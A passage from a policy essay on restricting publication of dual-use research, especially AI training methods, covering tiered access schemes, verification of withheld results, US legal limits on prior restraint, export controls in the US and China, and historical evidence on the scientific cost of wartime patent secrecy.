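The most complete working example comes from biology. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In a project that began in late 2023, Microsoft researchers found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that this software missed. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked confidentially with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations for ten months to study and fix the weakness. They published only after the fixes were in wide use.

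*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) reported in *Science* on 2 October 2025 that the weakness existed and that companies had improved their software. The sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, which holds them in several tiers. The lowest tier contains low-risk summaries, the middle ones contain sensitive technical data, and the highest contains the most critical software.

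A researcher who wants the material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts judges whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. Successful applicants sign an agreement written for the tier they will use, which includes a promise not to disclose the material. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk has fallen, and the rules set out how to pass everything to another trusted organisation if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. Most research groups would struggle to fund this themselves, because access has to be controlled long after a grant ends.

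Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS seems to have published figures since then on how many people applied, how many the committee refused or how long reviews took. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the scientists who need the material are getting it.

The project also had two advantages that a paper on training methods would lack. Defenders had finished their repairs before publication, and a DNA company could install the improved software without studying how the researchers had defeated the old version.

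### Who qualifies and what they sign

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks. They sort tools into four levels of risk and ask more of people who want to download a tool than of people who will use it on the developer's server.

| Risk of the tool | To download everything | To use it on a server |
|---|---|---|
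| Very low | No checks | No checks |
| Low | A legitimate affiliation | No checks |
| Medium | An affiliation and a reason to use the tool | A legitimate affiliation |
| High | An affiliation and a specific project that requires the tool | An affiliation and a reason to use the tool |

A developer can use an institutional email address to establish a user's affiliation. To confirm the user's reason for wanting access, it might hold a video call, check a passport and look for publications. To verify a specific project, it could ask for grant documents or call a colleague who knows the plans. Users of medium- and high-risk tools would also have to agree not to pass them on, preferably by signing an agreement instead of clicking a button.

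The server rules are looser because the host keeps control. It can count a user's requests, notice unusual patterns, block some requests and close the account. Toby Shevlane, in work after his paper with Dafoe, called this "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators run such tiers, whereas earlier schemes left them to developers. Regulators seem the right choice for training methods, since a company choosing its own readers would have reason to admit its partners and keep out its critics.

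Carter and Butchello based the framework on interviews and a workshop, and nobody has tested it against determined impostors. NTI still plans to define the risk tiers clearly and build a platform to demonstrate managed access. But similar procedures are already in use. Biohub's *Request for Research Access* tells applicants that a decision on using restricted biological terms and sequences may take up to 30 days. OpenAI's *trusted access for life sciences* requires an organisation to confirm that staff can report misconduct and that it has basic controls on insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access.

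An agreement covering a training method would need stricter terms. Readers would promise not to share the method or use it in any training run outside the approved project, and to report a leak within a day or two. They would also agree to have everything they open logged. The office could suspend a reader at once on suspicion, but it should then have to give its reasons and hear an appeal, since someone who loses access halfway through a project could lose a year's work.

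### Keeping data on a server

Doni Bloomfield, a law professor, and his colleagues proposed in *Science* on 5 February 2026 that the tiers apply to biological data instead of tools. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the controls in more detail. The proposal starts from evidence that some abilities depend on particular data. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks about viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of training. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models manage with less specialised data than the proposal assumes, and that the tiers would need revision if this became common.

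*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five levels of biological data, with stronger safeguards at each higher level. The vast majority of data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 1 would have access logs, download limits and software that monitors for unusual behaviour. At level 2, users would also have to prove their identity and carry a hardware key, and the data would contain hidden marks to help trace leaks. Level 3 would add approval of each use, and level 4 would add screening beforehand. The rules would cover only newly created data, and officials would lift them for a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

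At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they can use data but not remove it. A researcher sends in a program, the system runs it on the data with no incoming internet connection, and only output that passes a check may leave. OpenSAFELY in England handles health records this way. If someone trained an AI model on the most hazardous data, the model's weights would also have to stay in the system.

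Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to write precise rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a way to appeal. They point to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees can take months to answer requests for access to genetic data. Scientists have complained that some of these decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at research that officials dislike. The new rules would also apply to private laboratories, which US biosafety policy often covers only if they take government money.

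### Atomic access permits

The US government tried something close to tiered access for industry in the 1950s. Under a 1946 law, information about nuclear reactors was secret as soon as it was produced. A new law in 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors, but they could hardly design one without the secret data. So in 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission began issuing access permits. To get one, a company had to explain how it would use the information in its business and agree to protect it. Employees who would read the information had to pass a background check, which was lighter for Confidential data than for Secret data. The permits did not cover data on weapon design.

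This shows that a government can run such a system for ordinary businesses, at least when criminal penalties back it. The permits became less important for power reactors within a few years, because the United States and other countries published a great deal of reactor data around the Geneva conference of August 1955 and more afterward.

Two differences limit the comparison. A leaked reactor design was of little use without nuclear fuel, which the government controlled, whereas a leaked training method needs only chips, which many companies have. The Commission also wanted companies to use what they read. A rule about capability-relevant methods has the opposite aim, so the companies most eager to apply for access would be the ones it was meant to slow.

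### Announcing a discovery and withholding the method

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement posted by Anthropic (2026), they said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat and that the newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rest on different mathematics. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

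The companies did not name the affected algorithms. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings. Withholding the methods makes sense for cryptography, because a bank can switch to the new standards without knowing how anyone would attack the old ones.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Secrecy also made the official warnings hard to interpret, because outsiders had no evidence to check them against. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, while a joint notice it issued the same day with two other federal bodies found no immediate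 and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged.

Even so, the companies pointed attackers to the older standards by saying that the newer ones were unaffected. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told organisations after a briefing to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Those two methods are behind most secure web traffic. Defenders needed that advice, but anyone with a capable model could also learn from it which mathematics to work on, and that the work could succeed.

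The companies noted that laboratories outside the United States also do research. Two of the companies made discoveries separately, so another laboratory could too, though it isn't public whether the two found the same weaknesses. The discovery dates would help outsiders estimate how long rediscovery takes, but the companies withheld them along with other details.

Google had made a more informative announcement earlier in the year. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, announced that a future quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the computer's basic units), about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. They gave the size of the two quantum programs, or circuits, that would do it, but kept the circuits secret. Google instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which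 lets others check mathematically that someone has a solution without seeing it. The accompanying paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), argues that withholding the circuits was responsible because this kind of weakness is hard to fix, but that numbers without evidence can look unscientific.

The method stayed secret for two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits that needed similar resources and were slightly better on one measure. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's method, congratulated him. Gidney explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that four months before the announcement, his team had published a better way to multiply on a quantum computer for a different purpose. Multiplication is the most resource-intensive step in the attack, so anyone who read the earlier papers could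 apply the improvement there.

Gidney thinks the method wouldn't have stayed secret for long anyway. An announcement draws people to a small field, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. The announcement also reveals who could be threatened for the answer. He concludes, "We should just publish openly." His argument is strongest for a problem like this one, where the public number was precise and the ideas behind the solution were already in print. A vaguer announcement might have kept the method secret longer, but would have given defenders less information for planning.

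Training methods have the same weakness, because many are new combinations of published parts. An office could therefore publish the size of a gain without saying which part of the training produced it, or report the combined gain from several methods. Davidson's measure of how well a company's newest methods perform with last year's computation would give such a combined figure.

### Training methods and controlled servers

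Data are the easiest part of a training method to control. A filtered collection of several trillion words is slow to copy, and the download is easy to notice in a log. The office can put decoy documents in the collection, and if it closes a user's account, that user has little left to work with.

An idea is harder to contain, because a reader who has understood why a new optimizer works still understands it after the office closes the account, and can pass it on in a sentence. Hidden marks can't trace an idea that somebody has put in their own words. If each person has a 2% yearly risk of leaking, the figure used to illustrate the danger for review boards, a method known to fifty readers would have only a 36% chance of staying secret for a year. The agreement could forbid readers to use the idea elsewhere, but a company accused of doing so could answer, sometimes truthfully, that its own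 staff had thought of it.

Hosting the code doesn't always hide the idea either. Suppose a server took in a grid of proposed changes to a layer and returned the grid that Muon would apply. A user could measure how strong the patterns were in each grid and see that the server had evened out their strengths. To keep the method secret, the server would have to do the whole training run and return only the loss and the amount of computation used. Even then, someone allowed thousands of runs could learn a good deal by changing one thing at a time.

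The biological schemes also have a simpler idea of who is legitimate. They try to exclude people who want to cause harm, and most scientists don't. The rule on training methods is supposed to delay even an honest company if it has 100,000 chips. Checking passports and publications would not keep such a company out, so the office would have to ask whether the reader, or the reader's employer, trains large general-purpose models. This test would also exclude those companies' safety researchers, unless the office let them use the server without seeing the idea.

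A sensible design would keep data, code and recipes on the server, let a fair number of people use them, and show the idea to very few. If the valuable part is an idea that fits in a sentence, tiered access does little more than a refusal would, and the office should choose between an embargo and publication.

### Checking a claim without the method

The public part of a result is only useful if people can believe it. A company might exaggerate a gain to attract investors, or understate one to avoid regulation. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, describes what can happen when nobody is in charge of checking. In May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, without its code. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, repeatedly asked for the code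 but never received it. Scientists could use the system only on a website that allowed ten predictions a day and didn't accept new drug-like molecules, although the ability to predict how such molecules behave was one of the paper's central claims.

The paper did include pseudocode, an outline of the program in plain steps, but Wankowicz and colleagues expected that turning it into working software would take months. Over 650 scientists endorsed their letter, and after more than 500 had signed, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. Carter and Butchello report that academic users can now download the weights and anyone can use a version online. The pseudocode had disclosed the idea to people with the time and money to implement it, while everyone else was left without a tool. That division is close to the worst one for a rule meant to slow large developers.

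An office could do better by letting trusted outsiders audit the claim. The auditors would read the method, watch a training run and publish the gain they measured. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes something like this for a conference. A confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the sensitive material, and readers would get a summary, the reasons for each redaction and a statement of what the reviewers had looked at. Some authors would exaggerate their paper's sensitivity to avoid publishing their evidence, so the panel could move such papers to a more open tier.

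Hosted code would let more people test the claim. A neutral host would train one model with the agreed older method and another with the new one, and compare the FLOP each needed to reach the same loss. The host should count the FLOP itself and choose the test text only after the developer has submitted the code, so the developer can't train on that text. It should also tune the older method as carefully as the new one, because poor tuning would make the new method's advantage look larger than it is.

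Such a test is cheap on a small model, but gains can change with scale. A run of 10²² FLOP would take about 5,600 hours on one H100 at half its rated speed and cost about $11,000 at $2 an hour. A university could afford one or two such runs. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a run would cost millions of dollars, and everyone would probably have to rely on auditors who had inspected the developer's own run.

Independent replication is more demanding than rerunning the authors' program. Another team receives a written description under an agreement, writes its own code and tries to get the same gain. This can reveal that the result depended on a bug or on a setting the authors forgot to mention, which a rerun would not. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a tier in which approved replicators receive sensitive material this way. In a more restrictive tier, authors publicly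 register that they are withholding something and why, and release it when the risk has fallen. Replication also teaches the idea to several other skilled people, so it suits a method that the office expects to publish within a year or so.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid revealing the method, but they are hard to apply here. Google's proof concerned one small routine, while a proof about a training run would have to cover an enormous number of arithmetic steps. Producing such a proof usually takes far more computation than the original calculation. The software that makes and checks these proofs can also have bugs. About two weeks after Google's announcement, *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, presented a forged proof of an even better result. The firm had no new quantum method and had exploited bugs in Google's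 code, which Google then fixed. Google's scientific claims were unaffected, but during those two weeks someone without a real result could have produced a proof that passed the same check.

### Students, small institutions and foreign researchers

Access rules often favour people who are already well placed. TalkBank's *TBIBank Data Access Levels* explains that only established researchers can apply for its data on brain injury. They can get access for their students, but for less than a year. A doctorate takes several years, and a thesis on a restricted method would also need examiners with permission to read it. An AI company might later hesitate to hire a student bound by an agreement about a rival's method.

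Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy tend to favour rich, established institutions over new or poor ones, particularly in the global South. One wanted a person as well as software to judge unusual applications. *Beyond Release* (2025) raises the related problem that choosing users by their expertise in priority fields can miss unexpected contributions. For example, a statistician with no record in AI might notice that a claimed gain is an error.

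A draft NIH policy on data about people drew similar objections. NIH (2025) published the notice in December and took comments until March 2026. The draft would place eleven types of data under controlled access, including images of faces and health data as ordinary as height and weight. FABBS, a federation of associations in the behavioural and brain sciences, objected that the draft treats all eleven types the same regardless of privacy risk and does not distinguish data with names from data without them. It asked for tiers based on the likelihood and severity of harm. It also warned that data sharing and analysis could become concentrated in a few institutions that can afford the security.

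NIH published 142 comments. Lucina Uddin, of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that scientists in poorer settings can't readily meet the security standard, so the requirement effectively prevents data sharing. Susan Tapert, whose projects supply data to thousands of researchers a year, supported protecting participants but noted that the standard was written for government information with possible effects on national security.

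An AI rule could easily repeat this mistake by putting every paper that reports a gain in efficiency into one controlled tier. A mathematician's proof about an optimizer would then need the same security as a frontier company's data mixture. Most papers should be in a tier with no restrictions, as most biological data would be under the plan by Bloomfield and colleagues. Bloomfield and colleagues also want Congress to help pay for a secure system that small laboratories can use. Free server time would matter even more for training methods, because permission to test a method is of little use to a researcher who has no chips.

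Researchers also need career credit for managed release. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, notes that these committees took years to recognise open-source software. Most still wouldn't see a managed release as a comparable achievement, and the researcher releasing the work would also have to maintain the service for years.

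An American office trying to slow AI developers in other countries would be reluctant to show a method to researchers from those countries, and it would find a small university abroad harder to check than one in Ohio. Excluding people by nationality would also shut out many students at American universities. The office would preserve more of the science if it let foreign researchers run tests on the server and judged applications to see the method by employer and project. Researchers it turned away would still know from the public announcement that the method existed, and could look for it themselves.

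## Choosing the legal form

An office that shows a restricted method to approved readers can enforce the agreement they signed, but it has no such power over a university team that discovers a method independently and wants to publish it immediately. Stopping that team requires legal authority over it, and the available legal instruments cover different people.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Whom it misses | What it could carry |
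|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Companies and journals that sign, while they choose to stay | Everyone else | Recipe secrecy or an embargo among the leading companies |
| Employment contract | A company's staff, even after they leave | Outsiders, and an employer that wants to publish | Recipe secrecy |
| Funding condition | Grant holders and contractors, for the funded work | Privately funded research, including most frontier work | Tiered access, or a short embargo |
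| Export control | People who send technology abroad or show it to foreign nationals | Published research, and sharing among citizens at home | Limits on private transfers of recipes and code |
| Patent secrecy order | Inventors who apply for a patent | Anyone who publishes or keeps a trade secret instead | An occasional refusal or delay |
| Classification by statute | Everyone in the country | Researchers abroad | Any of the four rules |
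| Treaty | Governments that join | Countries that stay out | A common rule for several countries |

Voluntary agreements are the quickest to arrange. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for AI companies and the US government to cooperate on frontier releases. Later that month, one developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Half a dozen companies could make a similar agreement about recipes, since few others have any to publish. But any of them could leave when publishing served its interests better, and officials could not enforce the deal with threats. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court treated a state commission's "advice" to book distributors, backed by hints of prosecution,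 as censorship.

Patent secrecy orders are of limited use for restricting AI algorithms because they depend on somebody applying for a patent. Mathematical procedures are often hard to patent, and an author who wants a method to spread can post it instead. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can read patent applications, and if they think disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order normally lasts a year, officials can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American courts might treat limits on AI, trace a version of this power over private inventions to 1917. George Davida, who later dissented from the plan for voluntary review of cipher papers, received an order for a cipher device in 1978, but the government withdrew it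 within months, after protests.

A treaty like the ones MIRI has drafted could commit both the Chinese and US governments, which no national law can do. But under the leading opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a treaty cannot override US constitutional rights. Congress would still need to pass a law that could survive the same constitutional challenge as a purely domestic one.

### Stopping an author who has agreed to nothing

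Classification by statute could bind every author in the country, but it would be the hardest instrument to defend in an American court. It would rely on prior restraint, which means the government forbids publication in advance instead of punishing harm afterwards. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart voted against the government because he could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

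Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, lawful only if the government met Stewart's standard. Only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion, so a later court might word the test differently. A general appeal to national security would not be enough. They note that the government had direct evidence of what a nuclear bomb does, whereas at the time of writing nobody had shown comparable destruction by AI. They found no clear precedent for a restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

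A government lawyer would have better evidence now that AI models have found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography. But it would be hard to call the harm from a paper on an optimizer immediate, because the paper harms nobody until a company adopts the method, trains a more capable model with it, and then loses control of the model or lets someone misuse it.

Mark and Scher also expect the First Amendment's protection of speech to cover algorithms but probably not model weights. Researchers write training algorithms as text, which they read, teach and argue about. Weights are meant to instruct a machine, and nobody discusses them individually. Protecting algorithms would be a problem for a publication rule, because most methods relevant to AI capabilities are algorithms. University researchers would have the strongest claim to protection, and a court might protect company research somewhat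 less.

Their argument about weights relies partly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it. A federal court sided with him in 1996, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint on source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion so more judges could hear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the case ended without a final ruling.

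Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version of a program that only machines read. They say that the panel denied protection to object code, but the panel expressed no opinion on it, because Snuffle did not involve any. Their conclusion about weights is still plausible, but *Bernstein* gives it little support.

Later courts have often upheld limits on software because of what the software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. By that reasoning, a government might find it easier to restrict a program that filters training data than an article explaining how the filter works.

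Supporters of classification would cite *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had used unclassified sources and interviews, but the Atomic Energy Act treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. A federal judge in Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish because he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build the bomb sooner, which is close to the worry about training methods. About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case.

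No higher court decided whether Congress can make privately developed knowledge secret from the moment it is created, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether source code is speech. Neither *Bernstein* nor *The Progressive* dealt with a paper that adds a little to a danger created by many papers together, as most papers on training methods would.

### Consent as a way around the problem

Courts are much more tolerant when the author has agreed to the restriction. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had signed a promise to submit his writing for review, but published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book, although it had not claimed that the book contained classified information.

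A private company needs even less justification, since the First Amendment limits only the government. It can use contracts to forbid its engineers to disclose a recipe, and sue those who do. But the company can also waive the restriction and publish the recipe. If a law required companies to write such contracts, a court would probably review the restriction as one imposed by the government.

Funding conditions fall between a contract and a law. The government can decide what it pays for, but it has less freedom to control what researchers publish. Around 1990 Stanford University objected to a clause in an NIH contract for artificial heart research that would have let officials block publication of preliminary findings. A federal judge struck the clause down in 1991, partly because its standards were vague. The wording "no code or settings from runs above 10²⁵ FLOP for six months" should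 therefore be safer than "sensitive findings". The condition should also apply only to the funded project, since the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government could not use a grant to control what an organisation says outside the funded programme.

Tiered access suits this approach well. A public computing centre could offer researchers free use of its chips and access to a restricted dataset if they promise not to disclose the data. Researchers who decline these terms could still publish whatever they discover using other resources.

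### Classified or open

Federal policy has long discouraged intermediate restrictions on university research. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson recommended leaving most of this research open, but described a small grey area between open and classified work. The panel proposed that authors working in that area send a manuscript to the funding agency when they sent it to a journal. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish.

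President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in 1985, created no category between classified and unrestricted research. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control, the agency must use classification, and should decide whether to do so before it awards the money. Otherwise it may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work unless a statute provides for it. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001.

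Under this directive, an agency could not attach an embargo or a binding review board to an ordinary university grant. It would have to either leave the project unrestricted or classify it, which usually means security clearances, controlled rooms and no foreign students. Many universities do not accept classified work on campus. The directive protects researchers from a gradual spread of vague labels such as "sensitive", but it leaves officials with no milder option when a paper contains one dangerous detail, as the bird flu board found.

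A president could replace NSDD-189 with another directive, and Congress could create an intermediate category by statute. A statute seems preferable because it could define the category, set a maximum length for holds and provide for appeals, while a new directive could leave all of that to each agency. Neither change would do much about frontier recipes, because companies develop those with their own money and NSDD-189 does not apply to them.

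### Why export controls fit poorly

Export controls are designed to keep certain items from certain buyers, but a published paper goes to everyone. The Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on civilian technology with military uses, generally do not cover information that anyone can obtain without restriction. They also exempt fundamental research that researchers are free to publish. Commerce Department guidance has long allowed researchers to send a manuscript to a foreign journal without a licence if they intend to make it public. So even if the department added a training method to its control list, a company that needed a licence to send the method to one laboratory in Beijing could lawfully post it on a public website.

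Researchers who accept a milder restriction can also lose the exemption. If a university agrees to hold a result for six months, the result does not count as fundamental research until the hold ends. During the hold, the university may need a licence to show the work to a foreign student in its own laboratory if the technology is on the control list. An embargo law should therefore preserve the exemption during the hold.

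The US government recently applied export controls much more broadly than before, but to AI models rather than papers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the order unprecedented and contrasts it with the department's decision in May 2025 to rescind an earlier rule on AI exports. Mayer Brown notes that three earlier Commerce opinions had told companies that remote use of software was not an export. The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's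 *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The exemptions for papers did not change, and such an order can apply only to items that the regulations cover.

China's proposed controls have a similar gap. On 16 October 2026 two ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The official notice, reproduced in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a ministry spokesperson explains that a developer that wants to open-source a restricted technology for the first time would get an automatic licence.

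According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the draft would restrict the core technology of any large model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten most capable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro meets the ranking test but would be exempt because its weights are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceeds the parameter threshold and would not be exempt, since it is closed. The controls target sales of ownership, licences for use abroad and foreign takeovers. 荣 links them to Meta's attempt to buy Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins. The Chinese government blocked that purchase in April.

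The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list. Until they do, exporters must register covered transfers in advance. The draft would let DeepSeek keep publishing the kind of recipe that an American rule would restrict. However, Beijing could later delay or refuse the automatic licences. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that officials had already discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

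### Making each rule easier to defend

American courts sometimes accept licensing systems for speech if they contain safeguards. Mark and Scher list clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a burden of proof on the government. Most of these come from cases about permits and film censorship. Mark and Scher apply them to the release of AI models, which they think a government could regulate more easily than research. A rule on papers would need the same safeguards, but they probably wouldn't be enough. A film board could refuse obscene films because the Constitution does not protect obscenity, and there is no similar exception for papers about optimizers. The government would also have to show that the rule was narrow and served a compelling interest.

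An embargo has the advantage of a short, fixed term, but an automatic six-month hold would still be difficult to defend. The government would never have to show that any particular paper was dangerous, and in the Pentagon Papers case some of the justices objected to orders against the newspapers that lasted only about two weeks. A better design would hold a paper for perhaps two weeks, during which the government would have to persuade a judge to extend the hold. Its case would be stronger if it could name what it would do with the extra time, such as finding and registering newly dangerous clusters. An embargo that companies adopt themselves, as DeepMind did, avoids the constitutional problem.

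A review board looks at each paper, so it can give specific reasons for a refusal. Its discretion is a weakness, because courts dislike vague powers to license speech and a judge cannot easily check a guess about whether others will "probably" find a method within a year. After a refusal, the board would also have to go to court quickly rather than wait for the author to sue. In a 1971 case about obscene imports, the Supreme Court required officials to start court proceedings within 14 days. By that standard, a full review of about two months would be far too slow. The judge would have to hear the case in private, with lawyers cleared to read the method. A board that only gave advice, like the one for cipher papers, would not need these court proceedings.

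The recipe rule is probably the easiest of the three to defend. It is narrow, and much of what it withholds is data, settings and code that people use more than they discuss. Few of the companies would sue, since most already prefer secrecy. A developer of open models might, and could argue that the rule achieves little while equivalent Chinese recipes are online. Courts may strike down restrictions that fail to serve their stated purpose, so the rule should exempt any recipe with a public equivalent. It should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps two years, unless the government proves that a particular recipe is still dangerous.

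Any of these rules, if compulsory, would need a new act of Congress. Mark and Scher find that no existing agency has authority to classify AI research, and the Supreme Court now requires clear authorisation for rules of great economic or political importance. An agency would also struggle to keep its thresholds current. Under ordinary procedures, a major rule can go through two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and 30 to 60 days of public comment, which add up to seven or eight months, not counting drafting. At the growth rate Barnett measured, the computation behind new methods would rise about 1.8-fold in eight months. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this procedure. But faster changes to a publication rule would give researchers less warning about which papers they may publish, so Congress would do better to include a schedule for raising the threshold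 in the law.

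## How much science is lost when results are held back

Any rule restricting publication means that researchers in related areas never write some papers they otherwise would have, and nobody can count those papers directly. Economists have estimated such losses in other fields by studying restrictions that began or ended for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. They compare later work on the restricted results with later work on similar results that stayed open.

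| Case | Restriction | Closest option for AI |
|---|---|---|
| US patent applications, 1940–45 | Secrecy by government order, usually until the war ended | Refusal by a review board |
| Human genes sequenced by the company Celera, 2001–03 | Fees and limits on sharing until public release | Tiered access with a known end date |
| Genetically engineered mice in the 1990s | Burdensome licences, later relaxed | Tiered access with strict terms, then light ones |
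| US patent applications after a 1999 law | Publication about a year and a half sooner than before | A shorter embargo |

### Secret patents in the Second World War

The US Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during World War II, covering roughly one application in 25. In radar and cryptography, the share passed 60% in the peak year. Applicants under an order had no right of appeal and risked prison if they disclosed the invention. On 30 November 1945 the office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders, except those on nuclear work.

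Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that mass cancellation to compare the effects of long and short secrecy. Comparing secret patents directly with open ones would have been misleading, because officials had picked out important inventions, which later drew more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. A secrecy order delayed the grant of a patent filed in 1940 by about two and a half years, but had no clear effect on the grant date of one filed in 1945. For each filing year, Gross measured the gap in citations between secret and open patents of the same class, then checked whether secret patents were cited more, relative to open ones, as the delay got shorter.

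Across Gross's whole sample, patents kept secret for longer during the war were not cited less. But among firms outside the government's war research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to receive any later citation, relative to open patents. The effect was strongest for a first or second citation and undetectable at higher counts, so the most influential inventions were probably built on anyway. The difference appeared in citations from patents filed three or four years later, then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions rather than a permanent loss of the original ideas.

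Firms with government research contracts showed no such loss. They had a customer for secret work and could also ask permission to show an invention to trusted manufacturers. That permission resembles tiered access and may have helped, but its effect can't be separated from that of the contracts.

Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. When the share of a firm's wartime patent applications in a field that the government made secret was ten percentage points higher, the firm was about 2.7 points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50. The drop was 4.0 points for firms without research contracts and 6.7 for small firms. Across all firms, it was still about 2.5 points in the late 1950s, more than a decade after the orders ended. Some firms may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents. If that were the main reason for the drop, large firms should have reacted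 more than small ones, because they would find the switch easier, but they reacted less.

The evidence on commercial use comes from one company, the chemical manufacturer Du Pont. Gross took 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles and searched for them in five editions of Du Pont's product catalogue. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never evaluated for secrecy appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly.

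The secrecy orders seem to have worked. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. Gross can't say how much invention the country lost overall, because records of patent examiners' citations begin only in 1947 and the most heavily restricted fields were growing fast both before and after the war.

### Genes that Celera sequenced first

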